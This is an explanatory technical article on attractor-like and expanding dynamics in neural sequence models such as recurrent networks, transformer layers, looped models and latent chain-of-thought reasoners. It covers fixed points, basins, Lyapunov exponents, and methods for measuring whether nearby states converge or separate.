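# Attractor-like and expanding dynamics in neural sequence models, and what each implies for reasoning

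## Sequence models as repeated updates of a state

A neural sequence model is a neural network that makes predictions from ordered data, such as the words of a sentence. It might predict the next word or whether a review is favourable. As it computes, the model repeatedly updates a long list of numbers, called its state, until it produces an answer. A state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a run of the model is a path through that space.

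Suppose two runs of a sequence model reach nearly the same state. Further updates can shrink the difference between the states until it disappears, or amplify it until the runs give different answers. Either effect can help or hurt. Shrinking the difference can remove a rounding error, but it can also remove a detail that the answer depends on. Amplifying it can make a weak clue decisive, but it can also turn a small mistake into a wrong answer.

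The idea of treating a sequence model as a system that evolves over time comes from studies of recurrent neural networks and from neuroscience, where researchers describe the activity of a population of neurons this way, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recount in *Transformer Dynamics*. Researchers now apply the idea to reasoning in language models. For instance, *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that reason in hidden vectors, CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable expanding system.

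### Recurrent networks, transformers and one equation

A recurrent neural network processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its only record of the text so far is a single vector called the hidden state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, write the update as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where h(t) is the new hidden state, h(t−1) is the previous one, and x(t) is the current token. Their networks classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative using a weighted sum of the final hidden state's entries. Any information from the first sentence that the network needs for this classification must therefore still be present in the final hidden state.

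The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector per token instead of one for the whole text. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer, attention brings information into a position from earlier positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

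One equation covers both designs:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), input)

Here z is the state, t is the step number, and F is whatever the model computes in one step. A recurrent network fits this form directly. For a transformer, t is the layer number. Farid (2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*) writes a pass through the model as x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f<sub>ℓ</sub>(x(ℓ)), where x(ℓ) is the residual stream after ℓ layers and f<sub>ℓ</sub> is what the next layer adds to it. Every layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer.

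### What one step is

Two newer designs let a model compute for longer before it answers. Language models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The first design, the latent chain of thought, keeps these steps as vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced COCONUT, in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of picking a word and feeding in that word's embedding. CODI also reasons in vectors but is trained differently. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it is trained both to give the correct answer and to match, at chosen points, the hidden states of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. The second design, the looped model, sends its state through the same block of layers several times before answering.

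That gives five things that "one step" can mean.

| One step is | State | Same map every time? | Does input arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a token that a recurrent network reads | one hidden vector | same weights, but each token makes a different map | yes, a new token |
| a layer of a transformer | the residual stream at every position | no, each layer has its own weights | no, the text enters only as the starting state |
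| a latent thought | the newest hidden vector, plus stored results for the question and earlier thoughts | same weights, with a longer context each time | nothing from outside |
| a loop through a shared block | the residual stream at every position | yes | the original text again, in many designs |
| a generated token | all the text so far | same weights, usually with a random draw | only the model's own last token |

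The recurrent network in the first row applies the same weights at every step, but its update still depends on the input token. Fixing the token in F gives a function of the state alone, and different tokens give different functions. A text is therefore a sequence of maps, and *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) treats it this way. The oldest results about attractors concern autonomous systems, in which a single map repeats forever with no input. Most of the steps in the table differ from this in some way.

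Looped models come closest to repeatedly updating a state. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, write the update as z(r+1) = F(z(r); x), where r counts loops and x is the text, which stays the same. The state z includes the hidden vectors and the keys and values that attention stores for each position. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, calls this kind of loop a recall network and distinguishes it from an autonomous one, where the text only sets the starting state. Among language models, Huginn receives its input again on every loop, while Ouro receives it only at the start. The weights don't fix the number of loops, so Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, treat extra reasoning time as a longer run of the same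 map.

The shared block usually contains several layers, so whether the state appears to settle can depend on whether one counts updates by loop or by layer. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that when the whole block reaches a state it no longer changes, the state after each layer inside the block also stops changing from one loop to the next. These fixed states generally differ from layer to layer, so the state is constant when observed once per loop but repeats the same cycle when observed after every layer.

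A different problem with latent thoughts and layers is that there are so few of them. The models Duraipandian and colleagues analysed produce six latent thoughts per question, so a whole trajectory is six points. A transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, and Farid warns that notions about long-run behaviour apply to layers only in finite-time versions.

Generated text is the most awkward case to treat as a repeatedly updated state. Farid takes the state to be the whole text so far. This state grows by one token per step and can never return to an earlier value, so when a model starts repeating itself, only the recent part of the state recurs. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) instead uses a fixed-length window of hidden vectors that drops the oldest vector whenever a new one is added. A model normally draws its next token at random from the probabilities it has computed,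 so two identical states can lead to different next states. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely token. Always taking the most likely token makes the update a deterministic map.

A model can converge along one kind of step and expand along another. Farid measured this in Pythia, a family of open language models. Training made each Pythia layer stretch small differences more strongly, yet at low temperatures the same models generate text that falls into repetition loops, which behave like attractors. Jaca and colleagues call the path from one generated token to the next at a fixed layer "horizontal" and the path of a single token up through the layers "vertical".

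### Halving and doubling

A single-number state is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. The examples are two updates, z → 0.5z and z → 2z, each run twice, starting from 1.00 and 1.01.

| After step | 0.5z, from 1.00 | 0.5z, from 1.01 | Gap | 2z, from 1.00 | 2z, from 1.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
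| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 4 | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.12625 | 0.00125 | 8 | 8.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.063125 | 0.000625 | 16 | 16.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.0315625 | 0.0003125 | 32 | 32.32 | 0.32 |

Each run's column is a trajectory, the sequence of states the run passes through. Both maps have a fixed point at 0, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Halving moves every other state towards 0, so 0 is an attractor of that map. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that converge to it, which for halving is the whole number line. Doubling moves every other state away from 0, however close it is, so 0 is not an attractor of the doubling map.

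The map z → tanh(2z) is slightly richer and has two basins. The function tanh, common in recurrent networks, is S-shaped and squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Near 0 the map almost doubles z, so runs starting at 0.005 and −0.005, again 0.01 apart, move away from each other. Farther out the squeezing takes over, and the two runs end at about 0.96 and −0.96. Runs starting at 1.00 and 1.01 both end at about 0.96. The map therefore expands in one region and contracts in another, and its two stable resting places are enough to store one bit.

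The Jacobian measures how much a small change in the old state changes the new state. For a one-number state it is the derivative of the update, which is 0.5 for halving and 2 for doubling. For a longer state it is a matrix, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the new state changes with the j-th number of the old state. For models with input, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo distinguish the recurrent Jacobian, which measures sensitivity to the previous state, from the input Jacobian, which measures sensitivity to the incoming word. Whether nearby states converge depends on the recurrent Jacobian.

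A matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions without turning them, and the factor for each direction is an eigenvalue. Labovich illustrates this with a map that multiplies x by one factor and y by another. If both factors are 0.5, every trajectory converges to the origin. If the factor is 0.5 for x and 2 for y, the origin is a saddle point. Only states with y exactly 0 converge to it, and all others escape in the y direction. A fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

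Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same map repeats many times. The largest singular value is the most that a single step can stretch a small difference, and it can be much larger than any eigenvalue. Consider (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every state converges to the origin, yet the largest singular value is about 2.1. Two states that differ by 0.01 in y are 0.021 apart after one step and 0.020 apart after two. The gap returns to 0.010 after four steps and then falls below its starting size. Measurements over the first two steps would suggest expansion, and a sequence of six latent thoughts has only five transitions to measure.

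The Lyapunov exponent is the mean logarithmic growth per step of the gap between two nearby states. Over T steps it is (1/T) × ln(final gap ÷ initial gap). For the table, this gives ln(0.0003125 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 5 = −0.69 under halving and +0.69 under doubling. The strict definition uses an infinitesimal gap and takes T to infinity. A state of N numbers has N exponents, which *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines through the product of all the Jacobians along the trajectory. If the largest exponent is positive, nearby states separate.

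The definition's use of the product matters because layers that each stretch some differences can together shrink all of them. If one layer doubles x and divides y by four, and the next divides x by four and doubles y, each layer has a largest singular value of 2, but the pair halves every difference. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that the largest exponent cannot exceed the average logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value along the run. A positive average is therefore necessary but not sufficient for nearby states to separate. This distinction matters for the Pythia layers, because Farid found that as training makes each layer stretch more, the stretched directions of consecutive layers line up less.

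*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) extends this measure to networks that read a sequence, assuming that the statistics of the sequence do not change over time. We then compare two states that receive the same tokens. For example, if we add an input u(t) to the halving map, giving z → 0.5z + u(t), the input moves both states, but the gap between them still halves at each step. If u is constant, the fixed point is 2u, so it depends on the input.

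### Reading a trained network this way

Researchers have analyzed recurrent networks in these terms since at least the 1990s. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) turned this kind of analysis into a general method for networks whose workings nobody had designed. They trained a network of 1,000 units on a memory task with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally pulses +1 or −1, and its matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. The network therefore has to remember eight possible combinations of signs.

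To find out how it did so, they defined the state's speed as half the squared length of its rate of change and used an optimiser to search for states where this speed was zero. Starting from 600 states that the network passes through in use, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and sixteen were saddle points with a single unstable direction. The researchers then took one switch between two memories and gradually raised the strength of its input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the state's path passed closer to a saddle point and eventually went over to the other memory, so the saddle point marked the threshold between the two. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

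Sussillo and Barak left the input out of the search for this network, since the pulses are brief and the memories have to persist without them. A second network received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies, and it had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. Here they kept the input on during the search, because each input value defines a different dynamical system. For each frequency, they found a fixed point that did not exist without the input. Similarly, a looped model that receives the question again on every loop has a different map for each question, with its own fixed points.

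## What counts as an attractor and what counts as expansion

An attractor is where states end up after many updates, while expansion is growth in the gap between two states, over one update or many. A map can have attractors and still expand, and any continuous map with two separate attractors must expand somewhere. "Attractor" and "expanding" are therefore not opposites, although Duraipandian and colleagues use them as opposite labels for CODI and COCONUT.

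### Attractors

Mathematicians use "attractor" in several senses. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared definitions from the previous two decades and found no agreement on which was the most useful. His later lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), give a strict one. A set A of states is attracting under an update f if it meets three conditions:

- Invariance: f(A) = A, so updating every state in A gives exactly A again.
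- Stability: for any tolerance, however small, states that start close enough to A stay within that tolerance forever.
- Attraction: all the states in some neighbourhood of A approach A.

Under the halving map, the point 0 meets all three conditions. The interval from −1 to 1 isn't invariant, because one update shrinks it to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Milnor's notes show why stability matters using a point that moves round a circle of circumference 1, with the update τ → τ + sin²(πτ)/10. Every run moves forward and converges to 0, but a run that starts just past 0 first travels almost the whole way round. So 0 attracts every state without being stable.

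Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor does not require stability. Roughly, an attractor is a closed set that a random starting state has some chance of approaching, and no smaller closed subset attracts almost all the same starting states. His most extreme example is f(x) = 4x(1 − x²)² for x between −1 and 1, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. Near 0, each step multiplies x by about 4, so nearby states move away from 0 and from each other. But almost every run eventually jumps past 1 or −1, and the next update sends it to exactly 0, where it stays. By this definition, 0 is therefore the only attractor.

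A set can also meet the three strict conditions without determining where each run ends up. Under z → tanh(2z), the interval between the fixed points at −0.96 and 0.96 is attracting, yet almost every run converges to one endpoint or the other. Many definitions therefore also require that an attractor's trajectories connect all its parts. Yang and colleagues define an attractor of a looped model by attraction alone, a condition that the set of all possible states satisfies trivially. Showing that a model's states stay in a bounded region, or all enter one, therefore doesn't show that two runs will agree.

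Some researchers use "attractor" more loosely still. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that prompts about the same fictional world have similar hidden vectors at layer 24 of Llama 3.1, an open language model. They call the average of those vectors the "attractor". The clustering suggests that differences between the prompts shrank by layer 24, but not that later layers would keep the vectors together. The layer also depends on the subject. It is 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, use the term in a sense closer to the mathematical one. Their attractors include exact fixed points, stable regions and small recurring sets of states, provided that nearby states move towards them.

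None of these definitions involves a goal or a choice. Milnor's notes mention evolutionary biologists who objected to the word "attractor" because it seemed to imply a mechanism steering evolution. He replied that it only describes where typical trajectories go. The same caution applies to saying that a model near an attractor has "committed" to an answer.

### Four kinds of convergence

Halving is the simplest case of global contraction, in which every gap shrinks at every step. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (Lohmiller and Slotine, 2010) gives an exact test. If the largest singular value of the Jacobian stays below some number smaller than 1 at every state, the gap between any two runs shrinks by at least that factor per step, so all runs converge to the same end state. If the smallest singular value stays above 1, every small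 gap grows. Many maps meet neither condition because they shrink some gaps and stretch others.

Under global contraction, any two runs with the same input converge, but neither has to come to rest. If the input keeps changing, the state of the halving map may keep moving forever. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, describe this as convergence to a single trajectory regardless of the starting state, and distinguish it from the more familiar kind of stability, convergence to a particular point or set. The effect of the starting state therefore disappears over time. Labovich points out that a globally contracting looped model gives the same output for every text if the text enters only as the starting state.

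A system can have several attractors. The map z → tanh(2z) has two, so its final state depends only on the sign of the starting state. Which attractors matter in practice depends on where runs start and what input they receive, and a network with many attractors may be able to reach only one of them. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) therefore counts only the attractors that a network can reach from a given starting state with a given batch of inputs.

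The map (x, y) → (x, 0.5y), with both coordinates between −1 and 1, has a continuous line of fixed points at y = 0. Every run keeps its x and converges to the fixed point with that x. Runs that start at (0.30, 1) and (0.31, 1) converge to (0.30, 0) and (0.31, 0), so they never merge. The line as a whole is attracting, but no single point on it is. Because x is a neutral direction, the map can store any value along it.

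Such a line is fragile. If we multiply x by 0.99 instead of 1, the stored value halves about every 69 steps, and only the point (0, 0) still attracts. Labovich proved, under mild assumptions, that if a looped model receives its text only at the start, its fixed points are isolated for almost all settings of its weights. An exact line in such a model would therefore be a coincidence, but an approximate line, along which the state drifts slowly, may be good enough for a short task.

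Under z → −tanh(2z), almost every run settles into a cycle that alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96. Runs that start at 0.5 and −0.5 both approach this cycle, but they are always on opposite sides of it, so the gap between them settles at about 1.9. If we count two updates as one step, the cycle becomes two fixed points, each with its own basin, so whether these runs share an attractor depends on what we count as a step.

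### The boundary between two attractors

The slope of tanh(2z) is 2(1 − tanh²(2z)). It is 2 at z = 0, falls to 1 at about z = ±0.44 and is 0.17 at the two attractors. So the map stretches small gaps when z is between −0.44 and 0.44 and shrinks them outside that range.

| After step | From 0.5 | From 0.6 | Gap | From 0.01 | From −0.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.020 |
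| 1 | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.072 | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.022 | 0.040 | −0.040 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.004 | 0.080 | −0.080 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.001 | 0.158 | −0.158 | 0.316 |
| 8 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.000 | 0.921 | −0.921 | 1.842 |

The gap between a third pair of runs, starting at 0.01 and 0.02, grows about 25-fold, to 0.25, over the first six steps and then closes as both runs approach 0.96. Runs can therefore move apart early on and still end at the same value.

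Separation at the boundary happens in any continuous map with two separate attractors, A and B, not just with tanh. *Attraction and Repulsion* shows that a basin is always an open set, meaning that if a state belongs to it, so do all sufficiently close states. B has its own basin, so A's basin can't be the whole space. A's basin therefore has an edge, and a state e on that edge doesn't belong to the basin. Updates never carry e into A's basin, because any state whose next state lies in the basin is already in it. The run from e therefore stays at least some fixed distance from A. But some states arbitrarily close to e do converge to A, so however small the initial gap between their runs and the run from e, it eventually grows to about that fixed distance or more.

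The argument needs a continuous update. Layers and loops normally satisfy this, but choosing the most likely token doesn't.

When the state is a single number, the boundary between two basins can be a single point, as it is for tanh(2z). In higher dimensions, the boundary is often a surface of all the states that converge to a saddle point. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) describes a 15-dimensional recurrent network, trained to decide between two choices, in which one saddle point's surface separates two attractors. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports that the saddle points also lie exactly on the basin boundaries in a Hopfield network, which stores memories as attractors.

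Changing input makes the boundary move. In one example from *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, a run follows the moving boundary for about 230 steps before it starts converging to one of the two attracting trajectories. The first 200 steps look erratic, and you can't tell from them which trajectory the run will approach.

### Four kinds of expansion

The map (x, y) → (0.5x, 2y) has a saddle point at the origin. From (1, 0.001), five updates lead to (0.031, 0.032), which is 0.045 from the origin, and up to this point the run looks just like convergence to a fixed point. The doubling of y then moves the state away from the origin, and after ten updates it is at (0.001, 1.02). A starting y a quarter as large would prolong the approach by one step. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) reports weakly unstable saddle points in trained reasoning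 models, even ones that eventually settle on a single fixed point.

**Unbounded growth.** Under z → 2z, both the state and the gap between two runs grow without limit. Under z → z + 1, the state also grows without limit, but the gap stays constant. Yang and colleagues found that the states of some looped transformers drift to ever larger values, but this drift alone doesn't determine whether neighbouring runs separate.

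The gap between two trajectories can also grow without limit while the Lyapunov exponent is 0. Under the map (x, y) → (x + y, y), a difference of 0.01 in y adds 0.01 to the gap in x at every step. This growth is linear, so its exponential rate is 0. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes recurrent networks whose eigenvalues all have magnitude 1. For the same reason, any explosion of the training signal in these networks is polynomial rather than exponential.

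**Bounded chaos.** The doubling map on a circle doubles x and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.8 goes to 0.6. The state stays between 0 and 1, but two runs starting from 0.100 and 0.101 are 0.256 apart after eight steps. The gap doubles at each step while it is small, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69. Two points on a circle of circumference 1 can't be more than 0.5 apart, so estimating the exponent from the gap after 30 steps would give at most 0.21.

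Repulsion, as used here, allows states to return later. The doubling map repels states close to 0, but Milnor's notes show that most runs return as close to 0 as we like, infinitely often.

Adding a second coordinate that halves at each step gives the map (x, y) → (2x, 0.5y), with x on the circle, which has an attractor that expands. The circle y = 0 meets all three strict conditions, since every run approaches it, but almost all neighbouring states on it separate. Two runs that start at (0.100, 1) and (0.101, 1) are each within 0.004 of the circle after eight steps, but 0.256 from each other. The strange attractors of chaos theory also combine these two behaviours. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, describes them as bounded regions with positive Lyapunov exponents.

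Two states can move apart temporarily even when every run converges to the same point. Both eigenvalues of the linear map (x, y) → (0.9x + 10y, 0.9y) are 0.9, so every run converges to the origin. But each step also adds ten times the difference in y to the difference in x, and at first this outweighs the shrinkage. If two states differ by 1 in y only, then after n steps they differ by 10n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ in x. That is 10 after one step, 33 after five and about 39 after nine or ten. The gap then shrinks, but it takes 63 steps to fall below 1. If the states differ only in x, the difference shrinks by a tenth at every step.

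Matrices like this are non-normal, meaning they lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a bound for matrices that still have a full set of eigenvectors: differences can grow by at most a factor κ, which measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular. With κ = 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 0.99, the temporary phase can last about 700 steps.

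For recurrent networks that evolve in continuous time, *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) derives a test from the connection matrix. We average the matrix with its transpose and find the largest eigenvalue. If it is below 1, every disturbance decays steadily, and if it is above 1, some disturbances grow at first. Temporary growth may also occur in language models, since Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured strong non-normality in the layers of trained transformers.

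Whether this matrix expands depends on how we measure distance. If we replace the ordinary distance √(x² + y²) with √(x² + (1000y)²), the same update shrinks every gap by at least 9% per step. Lohmiller and Slotine show that a linear system whose gaps all eventually decay is contracting in some suitable distance, though its gaps can still grow temporarily in the ordinary distance.

Short measurements can't tell these cases apart. In the table, two states start one millionth apart, in the direction that grows.

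| Map | Gap after 5 steps | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z, or the saddle along y | 0.000032 | 1.05 | 10²⁴ |
| doubling on the circle | 0.000032 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| tanh(2z), one state on each side of 0 | 0.000032 | 0.94 | 1.92 |
| [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] along y | 0.000033 | 0.000027 | 0.00000003 |

Six latent thoughts have five transitions between them, and after five steps the estimated exponent is about 0.7 in all four rows. The long-run exponent is 0.69 in the first two rows and −0.11 for the matrix. For tanh(2z) it is −1.8, because both runs spend the rest of their time near an attractor.

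### The five parts of a well-formed claim

A claim that a model converges or expands needs to specify the step, the region of states, the directions, the time span and the size of the perturbation. For example, under the update tanh(2z), any two states between 0.5 and 1 get at least 16% closer with every update. Here the step is one update, and the claim holds for any number of updates and any gap between states within that region. There is only one direction because the state is a single number.

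In a large model, whether a step counts as contracting or expanding can depend on the direction of the perturbation. Jaca and colleagues compute two figures for the parts of a transformer layer: the stretch along the most expansive direction, and the average stretch of a perturbation pointing in a random direction. Suppose a step stretches one of 4,096 directions tenfold and halves the rest. A random perturbation shrinks to about 0.52 of its size, because almost none of it lies along the expansive direction. If the next step is the same, the perturbation grows to about 1.6 times its original size, because its component along the expansive direction has now grown a hundredfold. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) describes trained Sudoku solvers whose stability differs by direction.

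The size of the perturbation matters because a Jacobian describes only very small ones. At the attractor near 0.96, the slope is 0.17, so small perturbations fade quickly. Subtracting 0.9 from the state leaves it just above 0, and it returns to 0.96, but subtracting 1.0 leaves it just below 0, and it goes to −0.96. Labovich notes the same limit of his stability conditions, which guarantee attraction near a fixed point but don't determine the size of its basin.

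The labels that Duraipandian and colleagues give CODI and COCONUT specify the model and, by context, the step, which is one latent thought. The labels rest largely on the logarithm of the length of each move divided by the length of the move before. If the update were the same map every time, this measure would compare a run with a copy of itself one step behind, so it would cover only one direction, with a perturbation as large as the move itself. Over six latent thoughts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, each of CODI's moves is on average shorter than the one before. This does not show whether two nearby states would end up together.

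## How to test whether states converge or separate

The most direct way to test whether two nearby states converge or separate is to run the model from both. Other tests measure the long-run rate of convergence or separation, map the attractors, or find the boundaries between their basins.

### Paired replay

Run the model once and record its state after every step. Then run it again with the same input and random draws, but add a small vector to the state at one step. Plot the logarithm of the distance between the two runs' states against the step number. Repeat this with vectors in several directions and with sizes that differ by factors of ten.

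If nearby states converge, every curve of log distance against step eventually falls until it reaches the rounding error. If they separate exponentially, the curves for nudges that differ tenfold in size rise in parallel, about 2.3 (ln 10) apart, and flatten once the distance between states is as large as the region the states occupy. The slope of the rising part estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent. At an exponent of 0.69 per step, a nudge a tenth of the size takes 3.3 more steps to reach the plateau. If small nudges fade and larger ones don't, there is probably a basin boundary between the two sizes in that direction.

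Jaca and colleagues checked that the response is proportional to the nudge by nudging the vector of one token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, and measuring the gap in the middle layers. The gap grew as the nudge size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means exact proportionality. It stopped shrinking for the smallest nudges because the model's 16-bit arithmetic can't resolve differences below about 0.0005 between numbers from 0.5 to 1. A replay with no nudge measures this floor, which may not be zero, since batching and rounding on graphics processors can change a model's output even when it always takes the most likely token.

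During text generation, the distance between two runs' hidden states does not change smoothly. It may shrink while both runs pick the same tokens, then it jumps at the first token that differs. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fit these distances poorly, so they also recorded how many tokens each pair of runs generated before first differing. A pair whose tokens still match when generation stops may differ later.

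Both runs also need the input the model normally receives. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* reports that strong fluctuating input makes all runs of a random network converge to a single trajectory, even if the network is chaotic without input. Replaying such a network without its input would therefore show states separating when they converge in normal use.

Paired replay tests only the perturbations tried, over the number of steps run. If the distance between two runs is growing when the test ends, they may still converge later. For example, repeatedly applying tanh(2z) from starting values of 0.01 and 0.02 first moves the two states apart, then brings both toward the same fixed point.

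### Jacobian products and the Lyapunov algorithm

After a nudge of finite size, the gap between the original and nudged runs eventually reaches a plateau, which limits how long we can measure its growth. The gap from an infinitely small nudge never reaches the plateau, and the product of the Jacobians along the run gives its growth.

Multiplying the Jacobians together directly fails after a few dozen steps because the tracked directions all turn towards the one that grows fastest, as *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks* (2023) explains. Under (x, y) → (2x, 0.5y), the angle between vectors that start along (1, 1) and (1, −1) shrinks roughly fourfold at each step, and after about 12 steps the difference in direction is below 32-bit precision. Taking the singular values of each Jacobian separately doesn't help, because the stretched directions need not line up from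 one step to the next, as *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) notes.

The standard algorithm makes the tracked vectors perpendicular again as it goes:

1. Run the model until its state has reached the region it normally occupies. Choose m perpendicular vectors of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Compute the Jacobian J at the current state, replace Q with JQ, and advance the state by one step.
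3. Split the result into a new matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and an upper-triangular matrix R (a QR decomposition). The diagonal entries of R are the stretch factors.
4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry to a running total, and return to the second instruction.
5. After T steps, divide each total by T. The results estimate the m largest exponents.

For (x, y) → (2x, 0.5y), the exponents are 0.693 and −0.693. Starting with vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the algorithm gives:

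| Step | Stretch of first vector | Stretch of second vector | Estimate of largest exponent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.458 | 0.686 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.944 | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.996 | 0.501 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.62 |

The estimate is too low because the first vector takes about three steps to turn towards x. Leaving those steps out of the average gives 0.693, so a warm-up has to align both the state and the vectors before averaging starts.

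The QR decomposition takes the most computation, so many researchers do it only every few steps. Vogt (2023), in *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology*, found that longer intervals distort the most negative exponents but leave the largest ones nearly unchanged. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* recommends making a rough estimate from a short run with a short interval, then using it to choose the interval for a longer run. The difference between the largest and smallest exponents tracked determines how long the interval can be.

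If the exponents describe the system, the estimates should stop changing as T grows and agree between starting states. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) checks this by running the same network from ten starting states. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* reports that the estimates for a network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace* had nearly stopped changing after 100 characters. The calculation took about 4% as long as training.

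The Jacobian of a large model can be too large to store. With 1,000 tokens and 1,536 numbers per token, the Jacobian of one attention layer has about 2.4 trillion entries. Jaca and colleagues avoided storing it by computing only its products with a vector. They repeatedly multiplied a single vector by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, which gives the largest singular value of one step. For the largest Lyapunov exponent, we can multiply one vector by the Jacobian of each step in turn and rescale it after each.

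The largest exponent does not give the size of a basin, and a positive value from a finite run is consistent with transient chaos, in which the state moves chaotically for a while and then settles. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, estimated the exponents of looped attention models on Sudoku from 16 loops on one random puzzle. Their accurate models had largest exponents of about 0.1. They then checked one model with a paired replay, nudging the state after 128 loops and following the nudged and unnudged runs for 10,000 more. The gap between the runs grew exponentially, which is much stronger evidence of sensitivity than the 16-loop estimate. The replay is weaker evidence for the rate of 0.1. At that rate, a gap grows a thousandfold in about 70 loops, and they recorded only one point every 33 loops, so only two or three points would fall within the rise.

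### Many starting states for one problem

To map the attractors, we fix the problem, start the model from many different states, and record where each run ends and how long it takes to settle. If there is a single attracting fixed point, all the runs end at the same state. If there are several attractors, the end states form several clusters. If the states separate without settling, the end states stay scattered however long the runs last. A fine grid of starting states can also show whether the boundaries between basins of attraction are fractal.

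This test easily misses small basins. If 1% of starting states lead to some attractor, 100 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. The test may also find attractors that the model never reaches from its normal starting state.

The settling time depends on how "settled" is defined. Huang and colleagues divide the change in each token's vector by the vector's previous length, and count a token as converged once this ratio stays below 2% for the rest of the observation. In Huginn, tokens converge at different loops, and the loop at which a token converges correlates only weakly with its position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). A single settling time for the whole text would not show these differences.

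The ratio must stay low because a state can slow down near a saddle point and then escape. For example, the map (x, y) → (10 + 0.5(x − 10), 2y) has a saddle point at (10, 0). Starting from (11, 0.001), the ratio is below 2% from step 3 to step 8 and above it from step 9, as the state escapes. An observer who stopped at step 8 would record convergence at step 3. The full rule still allows slow expansion. The map z → 1.01z meets it at every step, yet the state and the distance between any two states double about every 70 steps.

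Attention patterns provide a cross-check on convergence in looped models. Blayney and colleagues prove that once the residual stream converges, these patterns change only slowly from loop to loop, so if they keep changing quickly, the residual stream has not converged.

### Searching for fixed points

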